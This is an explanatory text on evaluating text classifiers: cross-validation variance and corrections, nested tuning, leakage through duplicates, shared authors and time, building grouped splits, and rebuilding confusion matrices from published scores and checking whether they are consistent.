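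Developers often cross-validate and then train a final classifier on all the texts. They can learn little from the cross-validation score about whether that classifier turned out better or worse than average. For ordinary linear regression, Bates, Hastie and Tibshirani (2021) proved in *Cross-validation* that, for a given set of inputs, the cross-validation estimate is statistically independent of the final model's true error.

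Two classifiers can rank differently by average accuracy than by their results on a typical split. Eve and colleagues trained the language models BERT and XLM-RoBERTa on 3,000 Yelp reviews to predict star ratings. XLM-RoBERTa won on about 70% to 85% of single splits, but BERT had slightly higher average accuracy because XLM-RoBERTa occasionally failed to learn the task. BERT came first in 24% of the experiments when they used a single split, and in 56% when they averaged over 20 splits. A developer who can spot a failed run on validation data and retrain might reasonably prefer XLM-RoBERTa.

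Scores from different ways of splitting the data are also hard to compare. Lucca's word-count classifier had an accuracy of 0.733 on the fixed test set, while a similar one had 0.799 in five-fold cross-validation on all 722 emails. The amount of training data was almost the same (587 and about 578 emails), but the test emails and the details of the classifier differed. Lucca warns against comparing the two figures.

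### How much repeated splitting helps

Let σ² be the variance of the score from one split and t the share of texts in the test set. A common approximation for the variance of the average over K splits is:

σ² × (t + (1 − t)/K)

With a 20% test set, five splits reduce the variance to 0.36σ² and 20 splits to 0.24σ². More splits cannot bring it below 0.20σ², because they all reuse the same texts. This formula gives little reason to go far beyond five splits.

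Eve and colleagues found that more splits often help much more than this. They measured the "sample gain", which is how many times larger a single test set would have to be to achieve the same reduction in noise from the choice of test items. After 20 splits, it was as high as 11 on real images and reviews. In simulations with 200 splits, it was about 5 for a stable linear method and 10 for a small neural network. The formula assumes that a method gets the same items wrong regardless of which texts it was trained on. A neural network's errors change more between training sets, so averaging removes more of the noise.

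After three to five splits, developers can estimate when to stop. For each pair of splits, they can take the items that appear in both test sets and calculate how strongly the errors on them correlate. Multiplying the average correlation by the test share gives a "redundancy" r, and the sample gain from K splits is roughly K / (1 + (K − 1)r). With a 20% test set and 20 splits, a correlation of 1 gives a gain of 4.2, and a correlation of 0.25 gives 10.3.

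Retraining several times on the same split is easier to organise but less useful, because it averages out the randomness of training but not the effect of which items happen to be in the test set.

### Why fold scores are not independent

The ten scores from ten-fold cross-validation are not independent measurements, although researchers often treat them that way. Any two training sets share eight of their nine folds, and each test fold serves as training data in the other nine rounds. If the collection is unusually easy, all ten scores will be too high, and the variation between them can't be used to detect this.

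Bengio and Grandvalet (2004), in *No Unbiased Estimator of the Variance of K-Fold Cross-Validation*, proved that no formula can estimate this variance without bias for every kind of data. For n items in folds of m, they write the variance of the cross-validation score as:

(σ² + (m − 1)ω + (n − m)γ) / n

Here σ² is the variance of the error on a single item, ω is the covariance between errors in the same fold, which come from the same trained classifier, and γ is the covariance between errors in different folds. The usual formula keeps only σ². In simulations by Bengio and Grandvalet, the other two terms could contribute as much to the variance as σ² did. Repeating the cross-validation with new folds doesn't solve the problem, because it reuses the same data.

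Intervals calculated without accounting for the dependence can be much too narrow. Bates and colleagues simulated a classifier with 90 training items and 1,000 input variables. The usual 90% intervals missed the true error 31% of the time instead of 10%, and would have needed to be about 1.6 times as wide to miss it only 10% of the time.

### The Nadeau–Bengio correction

In *Inference for the Generalization Error*, Nadeau and Bengio derived a simple correction for comparing two training methods over repeated splits. Suppose there are J splits, each with n₁ training and n₂ test items, and s² is the sample variance of the J differences in score.

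1. If the differences were independent, the variance of their average would be s²/J.
2. In fact, the differences from any two splits have some correlation ρ. If σ² is now the variance of a single difference, the variance of the average is σ²(ρ + (1 − ρ)/J).
3. The correlation also makes s² too small. Its expected value is only σ²(1 − ρ), because whatever the splits have in common shifts all the differences together.
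4. Dividing the second expression by the third shows that s² should be multiplied by 1/J + ρ/(1 − ρ).
5. The true ρ is unknown, so Nadeau and Bengio use the test share, n₂/(n₁ + n₂). This turns ρ/(1 − ρ) into n₂/n₁.

The corrected variance is therefore:

s² × (1/J + n₂/n₁)

Suppose a researcher retrains the methods behind A and B on ten random 80/20 splits of the same messages. A's method leads by 1.5 points on average, and the standard deviation of the ten differences is also 1.5 points. Without the correction, the standard error is 0.47 and the 95% interval, based on a t-distribution with nine degrees of freedom, is 0.4 to 2.6 points. With the correction, the standard error is 1.5 × √(0.10 + 0.25) = 0.89 and the interval is −0.5 to 3.5 points, so the lead is no longer significant.

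With 100 splits and the same standard deviation, the uncorrected standard error would fall to 0.15, as if the researcher had collected ten times as much data. The corrected one would fall only to 0.76.

Nadeau and Bengio tested the correction on small samples from a letter-recognition dataset. The uncorrected test found differences between equally good methods far more often than the intended 10% of the time, while the corrected test did so about 10% of the time or slightly less. The correction is approximate and gives too many false positives if the splits are more strongly correlated than it assumes. scikit-learn's *Statistical comparison of models using grid search* includes code for it and applies it to ten repeats of ten-fold cross-validation. In that design, the corrected variance is about 12 times the uncorrected one.

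### Tuning and scoring on the same folds

Researchers also commonly use cross-validation to choose a classifier's settings. Neunhoeffer and Sternberg (2018), in *How Cross-Validation Can Go Wrong and What to Do About It*, found 42 articles in three political science journals that used the term "cross-validation". In 17 it meant tuning a model, and in 11 it meant estimating the model's error on new data. Using the same folds for both purposes causes problems.

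The best of many scores tends to overstate true accuracy because it is partly due to luck. Suppose a developer tries 20 settings that all have a true accuracy of 0.90 and scores each on 100 texts. If their errors were unrelated, the best score would average about 0.956. Different settings tend to fail on the same texts, so the real bias is usually smaller, but not zero.

Nested cross-validation keeps the two uses apart:

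1. Divide the texts into outer folds, for example five, and set one aside for testing.
2. Run a separate cross-validation within the other four to choose the settings.
3. Train on all four with the chosen settings, and test on the fold set aside.
4. Repeat for each outer fold and combine the results.

The outer folds may lead to different settings. This is not a fault, because the score describes the whole procedure, including the tuning. The main drawback is cost. With five outer folds, five inner folds and 20 settings, the developer has to train 505 classifiers. (Bates and colleagues use the name "nested cross-validation" for something else, a method of estimating the variance.)

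The same rule applies to every step that uses the labels, such as selecting input variables or balancing the classes. Neunhoeffer and Sternberg showed this on 2,000 simulated items, 5% of them positive, with 90 input variables that carried no information about the class. The true F1 of any classifier on these data is 0.05. When they discarded negatives only from the training folds, cross-validation gave a score close to this. When they balanced the data before dividing them into folds, the score was much too high, because the test folds were balanced too and even random guessing has an F1 of about 0.5 on balanced data.

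Neunhoeffer and Sternberg also reanalysed a 2016 study by Muchlinski and colleagues that used a machine-learning model to predict the outbreak of civil wars. When they followed the study's procedure, which balanced the data, tuned the model and then scored it on its own training data, they obtained an area under the precision–recall curve of 0.43. On later, unseen years, the figure was 0.07. The drop is larger than tuning alone would normally cause, because the procedure also had other errors. They add that the problem became apparent only when they read the article alongside the code.

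### The case against relying on a standard split

A standard split ensures that everyone tests on the same items, but it lets a whole field adapt to one test set, because researchers see which methods score well on it and publish mostly those. In *We need to talk about standard splits*, Gorman and Bedrick (2019) examined this for part-of-speech taggers, which label each word in a text as a noun, verb and so on. They selected nine taggers from 2000 to 2018 that had each been reported to have the best result on the same split of Wall Street Journal articles, and managed to run six.

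On the standard split, they reproduced the published ranking, and every pair of taggers differed significantly. They then retrained and tested the taggers on 20 random splits with the same proportions, roughly 80% for training and 10% each for development and testing. They did the same with OntoNotes, which contains many of the same articles with newly checked labels. The table shows how often the second tagger in each pair was significantly better, after a Bonferroni correction.

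| Pair | Original labels | OntoNotes |
|---|---|---|
| TnT, Collins | 20 of 20 | 20 of 20 |
| Collins, LAPOS | 20 of 20 | 7 of 20 |
| LAPOS, Stanford | 1 of 20 | 0 of 20 |
| Stanford, NLP4J | 19 of 20 | 20 of 20 |
| NLP4J, Flair | 20 of 20 | 20 of 20 |

Most of the ranking held up, with the clear exception of Stanford's 0.13-point lead over LAPOS on the standard split. Gorman and Bedrick see this lead as a sign of overfitting to that split. The evidence for this is mixed on the original labels, where Stanford had lower accuracy than LAPOS in only two of the 20 splits. A small real lead could easily miss the correction's stricter threshold. On OntoNotes, however, Stanford was worse in 14 splits, so its lead seems to depend on the labels as well as the split.

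Scores vary more for other systems. *What do we Really Know about State of the Art NER?* (Vajjala and Balasubramaniam, 2022) retrained three programs that find names, dates and similar items in text, using ten random splits of OntoNotes. The table gives their micro F1 in per cent.

| Program | Lowest | Average | Highest | Standard deviation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Spacy | 87.98 | 90.77 | 92.19 | 1.17 |
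| SparkNLP | 89.60 | 90.04 | 90.41 | 0.20 |
| Stanza | 87.77 | 88.34 | 89.09 | 0.37 |

Spacy has the best average, but its scores across the ten splits span 4.2 points. A paper that happened to use Spacy's worst split would have placed it below Stanza's average. In an ordinary paired t-test, Spacy and SparkNLP did not differ significantly, and both were significantly better than Stanza. That test treats the splits as independent, so its p-values are too low, but SparkNLP's 1.7-point lead over Stanza remains significant after the Nadeau–Bengio correction.

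### The case against random splits

Søgaard, Ebert and colleagues (2020) replied in *We Need to Talk About Random Splits* that random splits are also flawed, because the test texts come from the same collection as the training texts and so resemble them more than new texts do in practice. The researchers compared five kinds of test data on seven language tasks: the standard split, random splits, the longest sentences, a test set chosen to be as unlike the training data as possible, and new samples from similar sources.

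The table shows six of the tasks. Each value is an error reduction, (p − b) / (1 − b), where p is the system's score and b is the score of a simple baseline. A value of 0 means the system's score equals the baseline's, and 1 means its score is perfect.

| Task | Standard | Random | Longest sentences | Most unlike training | New samples |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Part-of-speech tagging | 0.961 | 0.962 | 0.960 | 0.944 | 0.927 |
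| Identifying a word in a sentence | 0.520 | 0.527 | 0.232 | 0.250 | 0.279 |
| Detecting swapped words | 0.800 | 0.808 | 0.695 | 0.706 | 0.450 |
| Writing headlines | 0.073 | 0.095 | 0.062 | 0.040 | 0.069 |
| Predicting emojis | – | 0.125 | 0.196 | −0.040 | 0.091 |
| Classifying news headlines | – | 0.681 | 0.720 | 0.634 | 0.618 |

Random splits gave better results than new samples on all seven tasks, including estimating translation quality. The gap was 0.358 for detecting swapped words but only 0.063 for classifying news headlines, the task closest to ordinary text classification. Results on the deliberately difficult splits were closer to those on new samples on average, but still too optimistic on four of the seven tasks.

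Random splits can raise some systems' scores more than others, and so favour a system that does worse on new text. When Søgaard and colleagues removed one component from their part-of-speech tagger, its score fell from 0.962 to 0.952 on random splits but rose from 0.927 to 0.930 on the new sample.

They recommend testing on several independently collected test sets or, where that isn't feasible, on several deliberately biased splits. How much weight this advice deserves depends on what counts as new data. Their tagger was trained on the Wall Street Journal, and the new sample came from the Chinese news agency Xinhua. Someone who only wants to tag more Wall Street Journal articles might find random splits realistic enough.

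Random splits can show whether a result depends on one particular division of a collection, which was Gorman and Bedrick's main concern, but not whether the result holds outside that collection. Near-copies and messages by the same author can also fall on both sides of a random split unless developers keep them together.

### Recent recommendations

Recent studies still find that rankings depend on the split. *Time to Split* (2025) reports that recommender systems regularly changed order on most of its datasets. *A Multi-Probe Audit of Clinical-Interview Depression Detection Benchmarks* (2026) compared 96 versions of a system that detects depression from interviews, using both cross-validation and a small official test set. The best version by cross-validation came 20th on the official test, and the official winner came 41st by cross-validation. When the researchers resampled the test set,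 the winner kept first place only 32% of the time. They do not attribute the disagreement to chance alone, because the official training and test data also differ from each other.

The advice in these papers varies with their purpose. Eve and colleagues, who study how precisely a method's score can be estimated from a small collection, recommend repeated, stratified splits. *On Challenges in Evaluation Methodology* reviews earlier papers and concludes that no single split is always right and that the choice should depend on the purpose of the evaluation. Vajjala and Balasubramaniam suggest reporting the lowest and highest scores as well as the average, and using other splits and test sets in addition to the standard one.

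A researcher who proposes a new training method can combine these designs, reporting results on the standard split so that others can compare theirs, and on repeated splits to show that the gain doesn't depend on the standard one. A forum choosing between A and B as they stand doesn't need to retrain either, so it can put all its labelling effort into one test set of its own recent messages.

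## Keep copies, authors and dates from crossing the split

Two teams can use the same collection and the same 80/20 ratio and still give their classifiers tests of different difficulty. If one team assigns messages to the training and test sets at random, copies of one message, replies from one quarrel and posts by one author can end up in both. The test set then contains messages that closely resemble labelled training messages. This is a form of leakage, in which information about test items reaches the classifier during training or tuning.

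If a share o of the test items has a match in the training set, accuracy is o × (accuracy on matched items) + (1 − o) × (accuracy on the rest). Suppose A's developers split a collection at random, and 30% of the test messages have a copy in the training set. A labels 98% of these and 86% of the others correctly, so its accuracy is 0.3 × 0.98 + 0.7 × 0.86 = 0.896. B's developers use the same collection but keep all copies of a message on the same side of the split, and B's accuracy is 0.880. A seems better by 1.6 points, but B is better by 2 points on messages that have no copy in the training set.

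### Copies of the same text

Gupta (2026), in *Spend Classification Without Leakage*, measured this effect on 1.26 million purchase records from California and Washington State. The classifiers read a short item description and choose a commodity code. Public agencies buy the same things repeatedly, so after a random split, about 61% of the test rows had a description that also appeared in the training set.

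Gupta compared the random split with three others. One keeps all rows with the same text on the same side of the split, one trains on earlier periods and tests on later ones, and one holds out whole suppliers. The table gives accuracy in per cent on the most detailed codes for DistilBERT and for a nearest-neighbour method, which copies the code of the most similar training text.

| State | Split | Test rows with text seen in training | Nearest neighbour | DistilBERT |
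|---|---|---|---|---|
| California | Random rows | 60.7% | 43.0 | 43.8 |
| California | Grouped by text | 0% | 34.5 | 40.4 |
| California | By date | 51.9% | 35.2 | 40.4 |
| California | By supplier | about 45% | 28.8 | 32.6 |
| Washington | Random rows | 61.2% | 87.5 | 87.1 |
| Washington | Grouped by text | 0% | 79.5 | 83.0 |
| Washington | By date | 27.2% | 81.3 | 84.9 |
| Washington | By supplier | about 42% | 83.5 | 85.8 |

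On the random split of the Washington data, the two methods' scores are too close to say which is better. On the other three splits, DistilBERT leads by 2.3 to 3.6 points. Nearest neighbour gains most from the copies because it can reuse the label of the matching training text. Grouping lowers its score by 8.6 points in California, compared with 3.4 for DistilBERT and 1.3 for a method that compares each text with the average text of each class. Because the drop varies this much by method, there is no standard amount to subtract from a published score. Gupta trained DistilBERT only once per split, so its lead could change somewhat with another run.

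Gupta also scored the seen and unseen texts of the random split separately. In California, a naive Bayes classifier correctly classified 56.0% of the seen rows and 31.9% of the unseen ones. But its overall accuracy fell by 5.1 points under the grouped split, from 45.9% to 40.8%. One reason for the smaller drop is that the random split's unseen rows are mostly one-off purchases, because an item that agencies buy often will almost always have a copy in training. A grouped test set also includes the frequently bought items.

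The lower figure can still be the relevant one. A commercial product from Gupta's company looks up known items first and uses a classifier only for the rest. Human reviewers accepted 32.4% of the classifier's 1,084 suggestions, close to the 31.9% for unseen texts. But acceptance rates varied by about nine percentage points among the three customers, so the close match may be partly luck.

### When overlap hardly matters

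Singh, Ganguly and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Solver Verdicts*, found considerable overlap between their training and test sets, with almost no effect. Their benchmark covers autoformalization, the translation of problems from ordinary language into formal logic. A classifier reads a problem and a translation, and judges whether the translation is logically equivalent to a reference version. The developers had kept the problem identifiers in the two sets apart, but some problems had entered the data twice under different identifiers, and 298 of the 950 test rows (31.4%) shared their problem statement with a training row.

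The classifier's ROC-AUC was 0.982 on the overlapping rows and 0.955 on the other 652, compared with 0.961 on the whole test set. The ranking of the methods stayed the same because the nearest trained rival was more than 0.15 behind. However, two versions of the developers' classifier differed by only 0.005, so overlap of this size could determine which of two closely scored classifiers ranks higher.

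The effect was probably small because a repeated problem does not reveal the label. Each problem has several translations, some right and some wrong, and only 44 test rows repeated both a problem and a translation from training. Given the problem without a translation, the classifier had a ROC-AUC of 0.521, close to guessing. In the purchase records, by contrast, the repeated text is the classifier's only input.

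The effect of duplicates also depends on the type of classifier. Roth (2026), in *Which Leakage Types Matter?*, put copies of test rows into the training data of 2,047 datasets of numbers and categories. With 10% duplication, the average gain in ROC-AUC was 0.37 standard deviations for naive Bayes and 1.11 for decision trees, which can memorise single training items. Roth leaves open whether this carries over to text, but Gupta's results point the same way. Readers therefore can't work out how much a score would fall without the overlapping items from their share alone.

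### Texts by the same author

A classifier can also learn to recognise authors instead of toxic language. Arango, Pérez and Poblete (2019), in *Hate Speech Detection is Not as Easy as You May Think*, examined a popular collection of tweets labelled racist, sexist or neither. One user had written 96% of the racist tweets and another 44% of the sexist ones. A rule that recognised only these two users would have an F1 of 87%. (*Examining a hate speech corpus for hate speech detection and popularity prediction* (2018) had already described a corpus in which three users wrote most of the hateful tweets.)

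Arango and colleagues reran two published classifiers with a macro F1 above 93% on this collection. Both had a simpler leak between the training and test data. Badjatiya and colleagues had learned word features from the whole collection, including the test tweets and their labels. Agrawal and Awekar had put three copies of each hateful tweet into the data before splitting it. With a tenth of the data in the test set, about 99% of hateful test tweets then have a copy in training, because the other two copies both land in the test set only about 1% of the time.

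| Macro F1 (%) | Badjatiya and colleagues | Agrawal and Awekar |
|---|---|---|
| Original procedure, three classes | 93.1 | 94.5 |
| Features or extra copies from training data only, three classes | 73.1 | 79.6 |
| No author on both sides, two classes | 43.9 | 34.9 |

The corrections lowered the scores by 20.0 and 14.9 points. In the second case, part of the drop may come from a change in class proportions, because the extra copies had also raised the hateful share of the test data from 32% to about 59%.

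The last row is harder to compare with the others because it merges racist and sexist tweets into one hateful class and averages over three test sets, which were 33%, 59% and 66% hateful. Recall on hateful tweets was only 15.4% and 3.5%, compared with between 48% and 81% for the separate classes after the first corrections. A likely explanation is that the racist tweets in each training set came almost entirely from one person, so the classifiers had little chance to learn how anyone else expresses racism. Class proportions can't explain the drop, because recall doesn't depend on them.

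To test this, Arango and colleagues limited each author to 250 tweets per class and added hateful tweets from another collection. With no shared authors, the two classifiers then had macro F1 scores of 78.4% and 75.8%. On a separate SemEval test set, their F1 for the hateful class rose from 21.1% to 52.8% and from 21.6% to 62.3%, even though the new training collection was less than half the size of the old one. So separating authors need not lower a score sharply if enough people contributed to each class.

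It can be reasonable to let the same authors appear in both the training and test sets. *You Are What You Tweet* (2020) proposes using a person's past tweets to classify new ones, and distinguishes this from a design in which some authors happen to be in the training data. Moderators who deal mostly with a forum's regular members may want to know how well a classifier does on those members. A separate score for newcomers would show what the classifier has learned beyond the regular members' habits.

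A similar distinction applies outside text. In *Fifty-Two Shades of Pig*, Swelam, Küken and colleagues (2026) audited 128 datasets of measurements over time. They explain that testing a model on new subjects requires a split by subject, while testing whether it recognises known subjects requires new recordings of them. The split broke the rule for its task in 24 datasets, and another 65 lacked the information needed to check. Text collections often omit author identifiers too, sometimes for privacy, but anonymous codes are enough to keep each author's texts on one side of the split.

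### Texts from one document or conversation

*Memorization vs. Generalization* (Elangovan, He and Verspoor, 2021) examines a dataset for classifying whether two marked proteins in a sentence interact. The same sentence can appear several times with different pairs marked. Keeping each source document in one fold lowered the F1 scores of three classifiers by 13 to 14 points. The best classifier, a biomedical version of BERT, fell from 77.9% to 64.4%, but the ranking of the three did not change.

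Groups can also be too narrow. *Mismeasuring the Life of a Line of Code* (2026) predicts how soon programmers will remove a line of code, and measures how often the model puts pairs of lines in the right order. This score was 0.83 with a split by file, but about 0.75 with a split by commit (a set of changes that a programmer saves together). Lines from one commit often last for similar lengths of time, even when they are in different files. Training on earlier data and testing on later data gave 0.72. A split by project gave the lowest scores, but it tests how well the model works on projects it has never seen, which is a different question.

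The same choice arises with forum posts. Keeping each thread on one side of the split tests a classifier on new conversations, while holding out an entire forum tests it on a new community.

### When to split by date

If a claim is about future messages, all the training messages should be older than the test messages. *Research Methodologies for Cybersecurity in Enterprise Environments* (2026) requires this of any study of future performance and notes that random and date splits measure different things.

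In *It's about Time*, Mu, Bontcheva and Aletras (2023) compared the two on four rumour-detection datasets of social media posts. They counted a test post as a near copy if about 20 or fewer single-character changes would turn it into a training post. The last two columns give BERT's macro F1 in per cent.

| Collection | Near copies, random | Near copies, by date | F1, random | F1, by date |
|---|---|---|---|---|
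| Twitter 15 | 23% | 2% | 87.9 | 52.9 |
| Twitter 16 | 30% | 7% | 91.5 | 47.2 |
| PHEME | 16% | 3% | 84.8 | 73.7 |
| Weibo | 14% | 4% | 91.2 | 87.5 |

Near copies account for only a small part of the drop on Twitter 15. In the random split, BERT was right on all 35 near copies and on 102 of the other 114 test posts. Leaving out the near copies would lower its accuracy from 92% to 89%, but the date split lowered it to 57%. Posts about the same event share names and details even when their wording differs, which probably explains much of the rest of the drop. When Mu and colleagues tested BERT on PHEME events absent from training, its F1 was 70.7%, close to its result with the date split.

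Separating training and test posts by date seems to matter more than which set comes first. *Examining the Limitations of Computational Rumor Detection Models Trained on Static Datasets* (2023) found that random splits also gave higher accuracy than training on later posts and testing on earlier ones.

Date splits often change the class proportions as well. In the date split of Twitter 15, 55% of the training posts were rumours but only 35% of the test posts, compared with 50% of both sets in the random split. Mu and colleagues therefore also tried a stratified date split, which sorts each class by date separately and takes the same share of each for testing. BERT's F1 hardly changed, at 52.8%, so the change in class proportions was not the main cause of its drop. However, the F1 of a simpler classifier based on word counts fell from 56.4% to 41.4%.

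The drawback of a stratified date split is that the training period of one class can overlap with the test period of the other. Whether it is worth using depends on why the class proportions changed. If toxic messages really became more common on a forum, an ordinary date split tests how well the classifier handles the increase. If the developers just collected the classes at different times, the shift doesn't reflect a real change on the forum, and a stratified split is better. In the Twitter 16 and Weibo datasets, the rumours and other posts came from entirely separate periods, so an ordinary date split was impossible.

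The effect of time varies between datasets. Roth found an average difference of 0.023 in ROC-AUC on datasets whose contents changed over time and almost none on the others. Splitting by date doesn't remove copies. Gupta left them in the date split of the purchase records because agencies do buy the same items again, and a classifier in use would receive copies too.

### How to build a grouped split

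1. Make a normalised version of each text for matching. Change it to lower case, replace punctuation with spaces, reduce repeated spaces to one, and replace usernames and links with placeholders.
2. Find exact matches between the normalised texts, then near copies. Elangovan and colleagues count the words in each text, ignoring very common ones, and look for the training text with the most similar counts.
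3. Put related items into groups. Besides copies, this can include messages by the same author or from the same thread, depending on the claim. Links form chains, so if message 1 is a copy of message 2, and message 2 is in the same thread as message 3, all three belong together.
4. Assign whole groups to training or test, keeping the class proportions as similar as possible, and check that no group is on both sides. Do the same when dividing the training side for validation.
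5. Only then select features, balance the classes or tune the classifier, using the training side alone.
6. Report the number of groups and the share of test items that have a match in training, with separate scores for items with and without one. For a fair comparison, do this for every classifier.

Identifiers are not enough for the second step, as Singh and colleagues found. The exact rule for normalising the text may matter little. Gupta tried ten rules on the Californian data, and the share of test rows with a match stayed between 54.7% and 61.9%. Finding near copies takes more judgement. *bioLeak* (2026), a software package for detecting leakage, lists the text representation, the matching rule and the similarity threshold as choices. The word-count method ignores "not", so "good movie" and "it's still not a good movie" match perfectly. It therefore helps to read a sample of matches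 before choosing a threshold.

Copies with different labels also belong in one group. They limit the accuracy that any classifier can reach from the text alone, since it must give identical texts the same label. The limit is the accuracy of always choosing each text's most common label. For the most detailed codes, it is 79.4% in California and 98.4% in Washington, so an accuracy of 78% would be close to the limit in California but about 20 percentage points below it in Washington.

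Scores for items with and without a match may also differ because of class proportions. In another collection that Elangovan and colleagues studied, F1 was higher on the test items most similar to the training data than on the least similar (63.0% against 56.4%), but accuracy was lower (77.5% against 85.8%). They suspect that the share of positive items contributed to this. Reporting recall and the true negative rate for each set of items avoids this ambiguity.

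On a busy forum, linking messages by both author and thread can join almost all of them into one group, which makes a grouped split impossible. The developers then have to group by the link that matters most for their claim, or split by date and report how many test messages come from authors and threads that also appear in the training data.

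## Compare published scores when the models cannot be rerun

Often a reader has only the two papers, because the developers have not released their classifiers or test messages. The published scores may still be enough to rebuild both confusion matrices. If so, the reader can compare the classifiers at the same prevalence and put an interval around the difference.

### Recovering the prevalence and the counts

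On a test set with prevalence π, missed positives make up a share π × (1 − recall) of all items. True positives make up π × recall, and for each of them there are (1 − precision) / precision false positives. The two kinds of error together must equal 1 − accuracy. Solving for π gives:

π = (1 − accuracy) / [(1 − recall) + recall × (1 − precision) / precision]

For A, this is 0.057 / (0.300 + 0.270), or 10%. For B, it is 0.150 / (0.200 + 0.100), or 50%.

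If the paper also gives the size of the test set, the reader can calculate the counts. Of the 1,000 messages in A's test set, 100 must be toxic. A recall of 0.700 means that A caught 70 and missed 30. An accuracy of 0.943 means 57 errors, so the other 27 were false positives, and A correctly classified 873 messages as harmless. The true negative rate is 873 / 900 = 0.970. With this rate and the recall, the reader can recompute every score for another prevalence. On a forum where 5% of messages are toxic, for example, A's F1 would be 0.617 and B's 0.432.

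All three scores must describe the same class at the same threshold. If A's developers had reported macro precision (0.844) and macro recall (0.835) without labeling them as macro averages, the formula would give a prevalence of about 18% instead of 10%.

### How much rounding matters

A published accuracy of 0.943 could have been rounded from any value between 0.9425 and 0.9435. Trying the extreme values of all three scores gives a prevalence between 9.9% and 10.1% for A. With 1,000 messages, only one confusion matrix fits these scores. If the paper had rounded to two decimals (0.94, 0.72 and 0.70), the prevalence range would be 9.4% to 11.6%, and at least 25 confusion matrices would fit.

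Rounding creates more uncertainty when a classifier makes few errors. An accuracy rounded to 0.99 could mean an error rate anywhere from 0.005 to 0.015, a threefold range. If precision is 0.95 and recall is 0.93, also rounded to two decimals, the prevalence calculated from the three scores could be anywhere from 3.9% to 13.8%.

Some papers report recall and the true negative rate (TNR) instead of precision. Since accuracy is the average of these two rates weighted by the class proportions, Baygin and colleagues recover the prevalence as (accuracy − TNR) / (recall − TNR). In their example, which uses B's rates at 10% prevalence, scores with two decimals only narrow the prevalence to between 0% and 20%, while four decimals narrow it to between 9.9% and 10.1%. When positives are rare, accuracy and TNR are so close that the rounding error can be larger than the difference between them. Precision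 and recall would have narrowed the prevalence to between 9.4% and 10.6%, even with two decimals. When recall and TNR are almost equal, as in another of their examples (0.91 and 0.90), the prevalence could be anything from 0% to 100%.

The table shows what different sets of scores allow, apart from rounding.

| Scores in the paper | What a reader can recover |
|---|---|
| Accuracy, precision, recall | Prevalence and true negative rate |
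| Accuracy, recall, true negative rate | Prevalence and precision, unless the two rates are equal |
| Precision, recall, F1 | Nothing more, because F1 follows from the other two |
| Precision, recall, number of items in each class | The whole confusion matrix |
| Accuracy, F1 | The share of true positives, and limits on the prevalence |
| F1 | Neither the prevalence nor the error rates |

The fifth row is useful because many papers print only accuracy and F1. The share of true positives is F1 × (1 − accuracy) / (2 × (1 − F1)), which is 7% for A. Errors are another 5.7%, but they could be all false positives, all missed messages or any mixture. The prevalence is therefore between 7% and about 13%. The same calculation for B gives 40% to 55%. These ranges are wide, but they show that the test sets have very different class proportions.

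You can't recover a classifier's confusion matrix from F1 alone, even if you know the class counts. A's F1 of 0.711 could also come from a rule that flags every message in a test set that is about 55% toxic. On A's own test set, a classifier that caught 90 toxic messages and raised 63 false alarms would have the same F1 as A, which caught 70 and raised 27.

### Checking whether the scores are possible

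Before relying on rebuilt counts, a reader should check that the published scores can belong together. Fazekas and Kovács (2024), in *Testing the consistency of performance scores reported for binary classification problems*, developed tests for this, and *mlscorecheck* (2023) presents them as a free Python package. For a single test set, the test works as follows:

1. Take the numbers of positive and negative items from the paper.
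2. Turn each published score into the range of values that would round to it.
3. For each possible number of true positives, find the numbers of true negatives that would put every score within its range.
4. If at least one pair of whole numbers fits, the scores are consistent. If none does, they are not.

Baygin and colleagues ran the package with a test set of 50 positives and 150 negatives, a recall of 0.8400 and a true negative rate of 0.9400. Only 42 true positives and 141 true negatives fit these rates, which makes 183 correct answers out of 200. A published accuracy of 0.9150 is therefore consistent with the other scores. An accuracy of 0.9133 is only 0.0017 lower but is inconsistent with them, because it would require 26.7% of the items to be positive and only 25% are.

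A reader can spot some impossible results without software. Accuracy must lie between recall and the true negative rate, so an accuracy of 0.95 cannot be right for any test set if those two rates are 0.90 and 0.92.

The test involves no statistical inference. If the assumed set-up is right and the scores fail, at least one of them is wrong, but the failure doesn't show which one or why. The cause may be a typing error, removed test items or an unusual formula. An added zero can also cause a failure. For example, a recall of 25 / 30 is 0.833 to three decimals, but will fail a four-decimal check if the paper prints it as 0.8330.

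Passing the test is weaker evidence than failing it, since wrong scores can also be consistent with each other by chance. Fazekas and Kovács estimated how often the test catches particular errors. On three skin-image classification tasks, it always detected when the last digit of the accuracy was off by one, if the scores had at least three decimals. It is less reliable for some other errors and for scores with fewer decimals.

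### When the scores are averages over folds

Scores averaged over cross-validation folds can fail the single-set test even if they are correct. Baygin and colleagues give an example with five folds of 100 items, of which between 10 and 30 are positive:

| | Accuracy | Recall | True negative rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Counts pooled over the folds | 0.888 | 0.840 | 0.900 |
| Average of the fold scores | 0.888 | 0.847 | 0.899 |

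Averaging counts every fold equally, however many positives the fold has, so the averages don't satisfy the equation that links accuracy to the two rates on a single test set. Solving that equation with the averages gives a prevalence of 21.3%, but the true figure is 20%. The package rejected the averages when it treated them as scores from one pooled set and accepted them when it treated them as fold averages.

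When published scores are averages over folds, Fazekas and Kovács test whether any whole-number counts of true positives and true negatives in each fold could produce them. In their example, five folds contain 502 positives and 1,001 negatives in total, with an average recall of 0.7391 and an average true negative rate of 0.8741. An average accuracy of 0.8290 is consistent with these scores, but 0.8280 is not. The folds are nearly equal in size and each is about one-third positive, so the average accuracy has to be close to one-third of the recall plus two-thirds of the true negative rate, which is 0.829.

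This version covers only accuracy, recall, the true negative rate and balanced accuracy. Precision and F1 have denominators that vary with the classifier's decisions, which makes the search much harder. If a paper doesn't explain how it combined the folds, a reader can run both versions, and should call the scores inconsistent only if they fail both.

Fazekas and Kovács applied the test to a study that predicted premature birth from electrical signals. The data had 38 positive and 262 negative records, or 12.7% positives. The study reported an accuracy of 0.9447, a recall of 0.9139 and a true negative rate of 0.9733 from five-fold cross-validation. From these scores, the simple formula gives a prevalence of about 48% instead of 12.7%. Fazekas and Kovács tried all 918 ways of distributing the records over five folds, and none could produce the scores.

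The study's developers had created artificial positive records to bring the total to 244, but did not make clear whether they used these only for training. With 244 positives, the scores become possible. This suggests that they created the records before dividing the data, so near-copies of test records ended up in the training folds. Another team had reached the same conclusion by reimplementing the methods of 11 such studies. The test is quicker than reimplementation but can miss the flaw. In simulations, it caught 71% of cases when scores had four decimals, and fewer when they had two or three.

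### Rankings built on unreliable scores

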